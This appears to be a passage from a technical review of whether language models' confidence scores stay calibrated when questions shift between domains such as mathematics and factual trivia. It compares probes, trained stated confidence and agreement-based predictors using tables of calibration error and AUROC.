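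She and her colleagues recommend retrieving by default in any medical domain where nobody has tested the model's confidence. For these specialist questions, the low accuracy alone justifies that advice. With 85% of the answers wrong, even a system with a perfect confidence score would need to retrieve for 85% of the questions. Rescaling the scores with a few labelled specialist answers would also help, because it would lower every score to about 15%, and a system with an ordinary threshold would then always retrieve. Knowing that a domain is hard is enough to make this decision, but not enough for a doctor to know which answers to trust.

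### Moving probes between facts and mathematics

A probe trained in one domain may not work in another. Yang and colleagues trained probes to read Qwen3-8B's activations at the end of a question and predict how often the model would answer it correctly. They tested each probe on other question sets. The table gives the average squared error.

| Probe trained on | TriviaQA (facts) | SimpleQA (facts) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) |
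|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.127 |
| SimpleQA | 0.426 | 0.031 | 0.437 | 0.223 |
| GSM8K | 0.216 | 0.518 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| MATH | 0.324 | 0.857 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| None (random numbers) | 0.287 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.278 |

Probes transferred well between the two mathematics sets. Transfer between mathematics and factual questions ranged from fair to far worse than random predictions. The probe trained on MATH had an error of 0.857 on SimpleQA, which is possible only if it predicted success on nearly every question when the model nearly always fails them.

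Much of the error seems to come from probes learning the usual success rate on their training set. Qwen solved 94% of the GSM8K problems, 83% of MATH, 60% of TriviaQA and 3% of SimpleQA, and the largest errors occurred where these rates differed most. This happened even between sets of factual questions: the probe trained on SimpleQA did worse than random numbers on TriviaQA. But success rates don't explain every result. Although gpt-oss-20b was 65% accurate on TriviaQA and 96% on GSM8K, its TriviaQA probe had an error of 0.027 on GSM8K, slightly lower than that of the probe trained on GSM8K itself (0.029).

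Squared error rises both when a probe's scores shift in scale and when they no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. Yang and colleagues give no separate measure of ranking for the transferred probes, so some of them might work well after rescaling.

A probe trained on TriviaQA and GSM8K together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. On MMLU's exam questions, which were not in its training data, it beat both single-dataset probes for only one of the three models.

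### Training a model's stated confidence on mathematics

Researchers can also train the model itself to state better-calibrated confidence. They usually train it on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two Cohere models this way, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The model is rewarded when the first confidence matches the share of its attempts at that problem that succeed, and when the second matches whether that answer is right. The table gives results for the second confidence.

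| Questions | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The 7-billion-parameter model shows both failures. On SimpleQA, its confidence was about 30 points too high but still partly separated right answers from wrong ones, so the error was mainly a shifted scale. On GPQA, its confidence was only 9 points off on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Training had greatly improved its ECE on GPQA, from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC barely changed (0.584 before, 0.585 after).

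On TriviaQA, both models ranked their answers by confidence at least as well as on mathematics. This is the study's best case for transfer, though the smaller model already had an AUROC of 0.763 there before any confidence training.

Good calibration in a familiar domain can be misleading, as one of the comparison methods shows. This method elicits confidence only before the model reasons. With the larger model, it had an ECE of 0.023 on new mathematics problems, almost the best in the study, but an AUROC of 0.508. The model had apparently learned to give nearly the same number every time, close to its usual success rate of 83%. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was 4.9% and its ECE was 0.756, about what one would expect if it kept giving 80%.

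Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, so that the earlier number was trained on individual answers and the later number on average success. In the smaller model, this made almost no difference to ECE on mathematics, the training domain (0.024, against 0.028 for the normal version). On SimpleQA, however, the swapped version had an ECE of 0.529, against 0.296 for the normal one. Testing only on mathematics would not have shown that the swapped version was worse calibrated on SimpleQA.

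They suggest that the normal version does better because the model first judges how solvable a question looks from cues such as its subject, format and difficulty. If so, the gain comes from better summary knowledge. The smaller model's later number depended only slightly on the actual answer. On average, it was 5 points higher than the earlier number for right answers and 4 points lower for wrong ones.

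### Where calibration carried over

Some confidence scores have stayed fairly well calibrated when the questions changed. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a judge model had correctly picked the better of two responses, then tested the probes on two new benchmarks. On the difficult JudgeBench, the probes had a lower ECE than both stated confidence and sample agreement for seven of eight judges. For Qwen 32B, the probe's ECE was 0.059, compared with 0.107 for stated confidence.

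On the easier RewardBench, the probes had a higher ECE than stated confidence for all eight judges. The judges were usually right on this benchmark, so their stated confidence, which was always high, happened to match their accuracy. The probes were too cautious, which means their scale was shifted in the other direction. Radharapu and colleagues also found that verdicts with high probe confidence were especially accurate, which suggests that the probes still ranked verdicts by how likely they were to be correct.

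Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, estimated a model's confidence without labelled answers. They sampled two answers to each question and trained a small predictor to estimate, from the model's activations on one answer, whether the other would agree with it. They then used further pairs of answers to rescale its output. When they trained the predictor on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it in other languages, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for token probability.

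The learned predictor transferred less well when the question set changed. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one mathematics set and tested it on another, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.095, about twice its error without a shift and barely better than plain token probability (0.101). A simpler version, which only rescaled token probability to match agreement, had an ECE of 0.045 on mathematics without a shift but 0.140 across the two sets, which is worse than not rescaling. The rescaling relied on summary knowledge about one set of questions. Zollo and colleagues did not test transfer between mathematics and facts.

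In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right, based on the model's activations over each answer. The training data were the model's attempts at mathematics problems during reinforcement learning, which a program had marked right or wrong. The researchers then applied the network to five sets of factual questions.

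The model's accuracy was 63.8% on the mathematics tests and 31.1% on the factual ones, but one version of the network had almost the same ECE on both (0.103 and 0.104). The version that ranked answers best did so less well on the factual tests, where its AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.726. Its confidence also roughly followed accuracy across the factual sets, which would not happen if the network simply gave middling confidence to anything unfamiliar. Its average confidence was 54% on WebQuestions, where the model's accuracy was 57%, and 35% on ComplexWebQuestions, where accuracy was 34%.

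Token probability is a useful comparison because nobody had fitted it to either domain. Its ECE rose from 0.172 to 0.559, and its AUROC fell from 0.843 to 0.717. It ranked the factual answers almost as well as the trained network did, and agreement among sampled answers ranked them slightly better (0.739). The network therefore did better on facts almost entirely because the overall level of its confidence had shifted with the model's accuracy.

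### What distinguishes the successes

Some of the successful transfers were between similar domains. Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on comparisons that included mathematics, coding, general knowledge and chat, and the new benchmarks required the same kind of judgement on similar material. Zollo and colleagues' test changed the language, but the subject was still mathematics. When the topics change, as in the ParaRel questions split by topic, a probe can lose much of its discrimination.

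Comparing Ni and colleagues' result with Yang and colleagues' failures is more informative because both involve a domain change of the same size. Yang and colleagues' probes read only the question, while Ni and colleagues' network also reads the answer. Ni and colleagues also trained their network on attempts from throughout the model's training, including the early stages, when the model failed more often.

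The same network did worse on facts when it learned only from the finished model's answers, with an ECE of 0.176. Reading the answer is therefore not enough for good calibration, and training on varied failures seems to help. But Ni and colleagues' factual questions were also easier. The model got at least 11% right on every set, whereas Yang and colleagues' probes and Finlay and colleagues' models failed worst on SimpleQA, where accuracy was 3% to 5%.

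An average can also hide a failure that affects only some cases. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests a separate program that watches a coding agent work and predicts whether it will succeed. The test used agents that the program had not seen in training, rather than a new domain. Across ten agents, Cao found no broad differences in how well calibration transferred. But predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were off by about 14 points, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were off by about 11. These errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents and the sample of tasks.

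### Sentence forms tied to domains

Models may have trouble in a new domain partly because they learn which sentence forms usually go with which subjects. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) calls this a spurious correlation between syntax and domain. In one example, a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of adverb, verb, name and verb.

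They created the correlation deliberately in OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts from Wikipedia, always using a different grammatical pattern for each kind of fact, such as a country or a genre. The wording was neutral, as in "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that only the pattern indicated the kind of fact. They then tested the models on the same facts in their usual pattern, in a paraphrase, and in the pattern used for another kind of fact.

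| Model | Usual form | Paraphrase | Form from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 84% | 40% |

A paraphrase also has an unfamiliar form, so the middle column shows how much damage unfamiliarity does by itself. In all three models, a form that belonged to the wrong subject did more damage. The models also relied on form over meaning. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave the original answer 90% of the time.

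Shaib and colleagues' evidence is weaker for models they did not train themselves. When labelling the sentiment of short texts, GPT-4o was 69% accurate with reworded versions of familiar prompt forms and 36% accurate with reworded versions of other forms. But they could not check GPT-4o's training data, so they called a form familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. Accuracy was therefore bound to be lower with the other forms, whether or not the model had associated them with a different subject.

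Shaib and colleagues report accuracy, not confidence, so the link to calibration is an inference. If a model or a probe also uses sentence form as a cue to whether an answer is right, its confidence could stay near 92% when the form no longer fits the subject and accuracy drops to 51%. If every question in the new domain had a mismatched form, confidence would mainly be too high throughout, which rescaling could correct. If only some did, reliable and unreliable answers would get the same high confidence, and part of the ranking of answers by reliability would be lost. Recording the models' confidence in the same three conditions would show whether it falls with accuracy.
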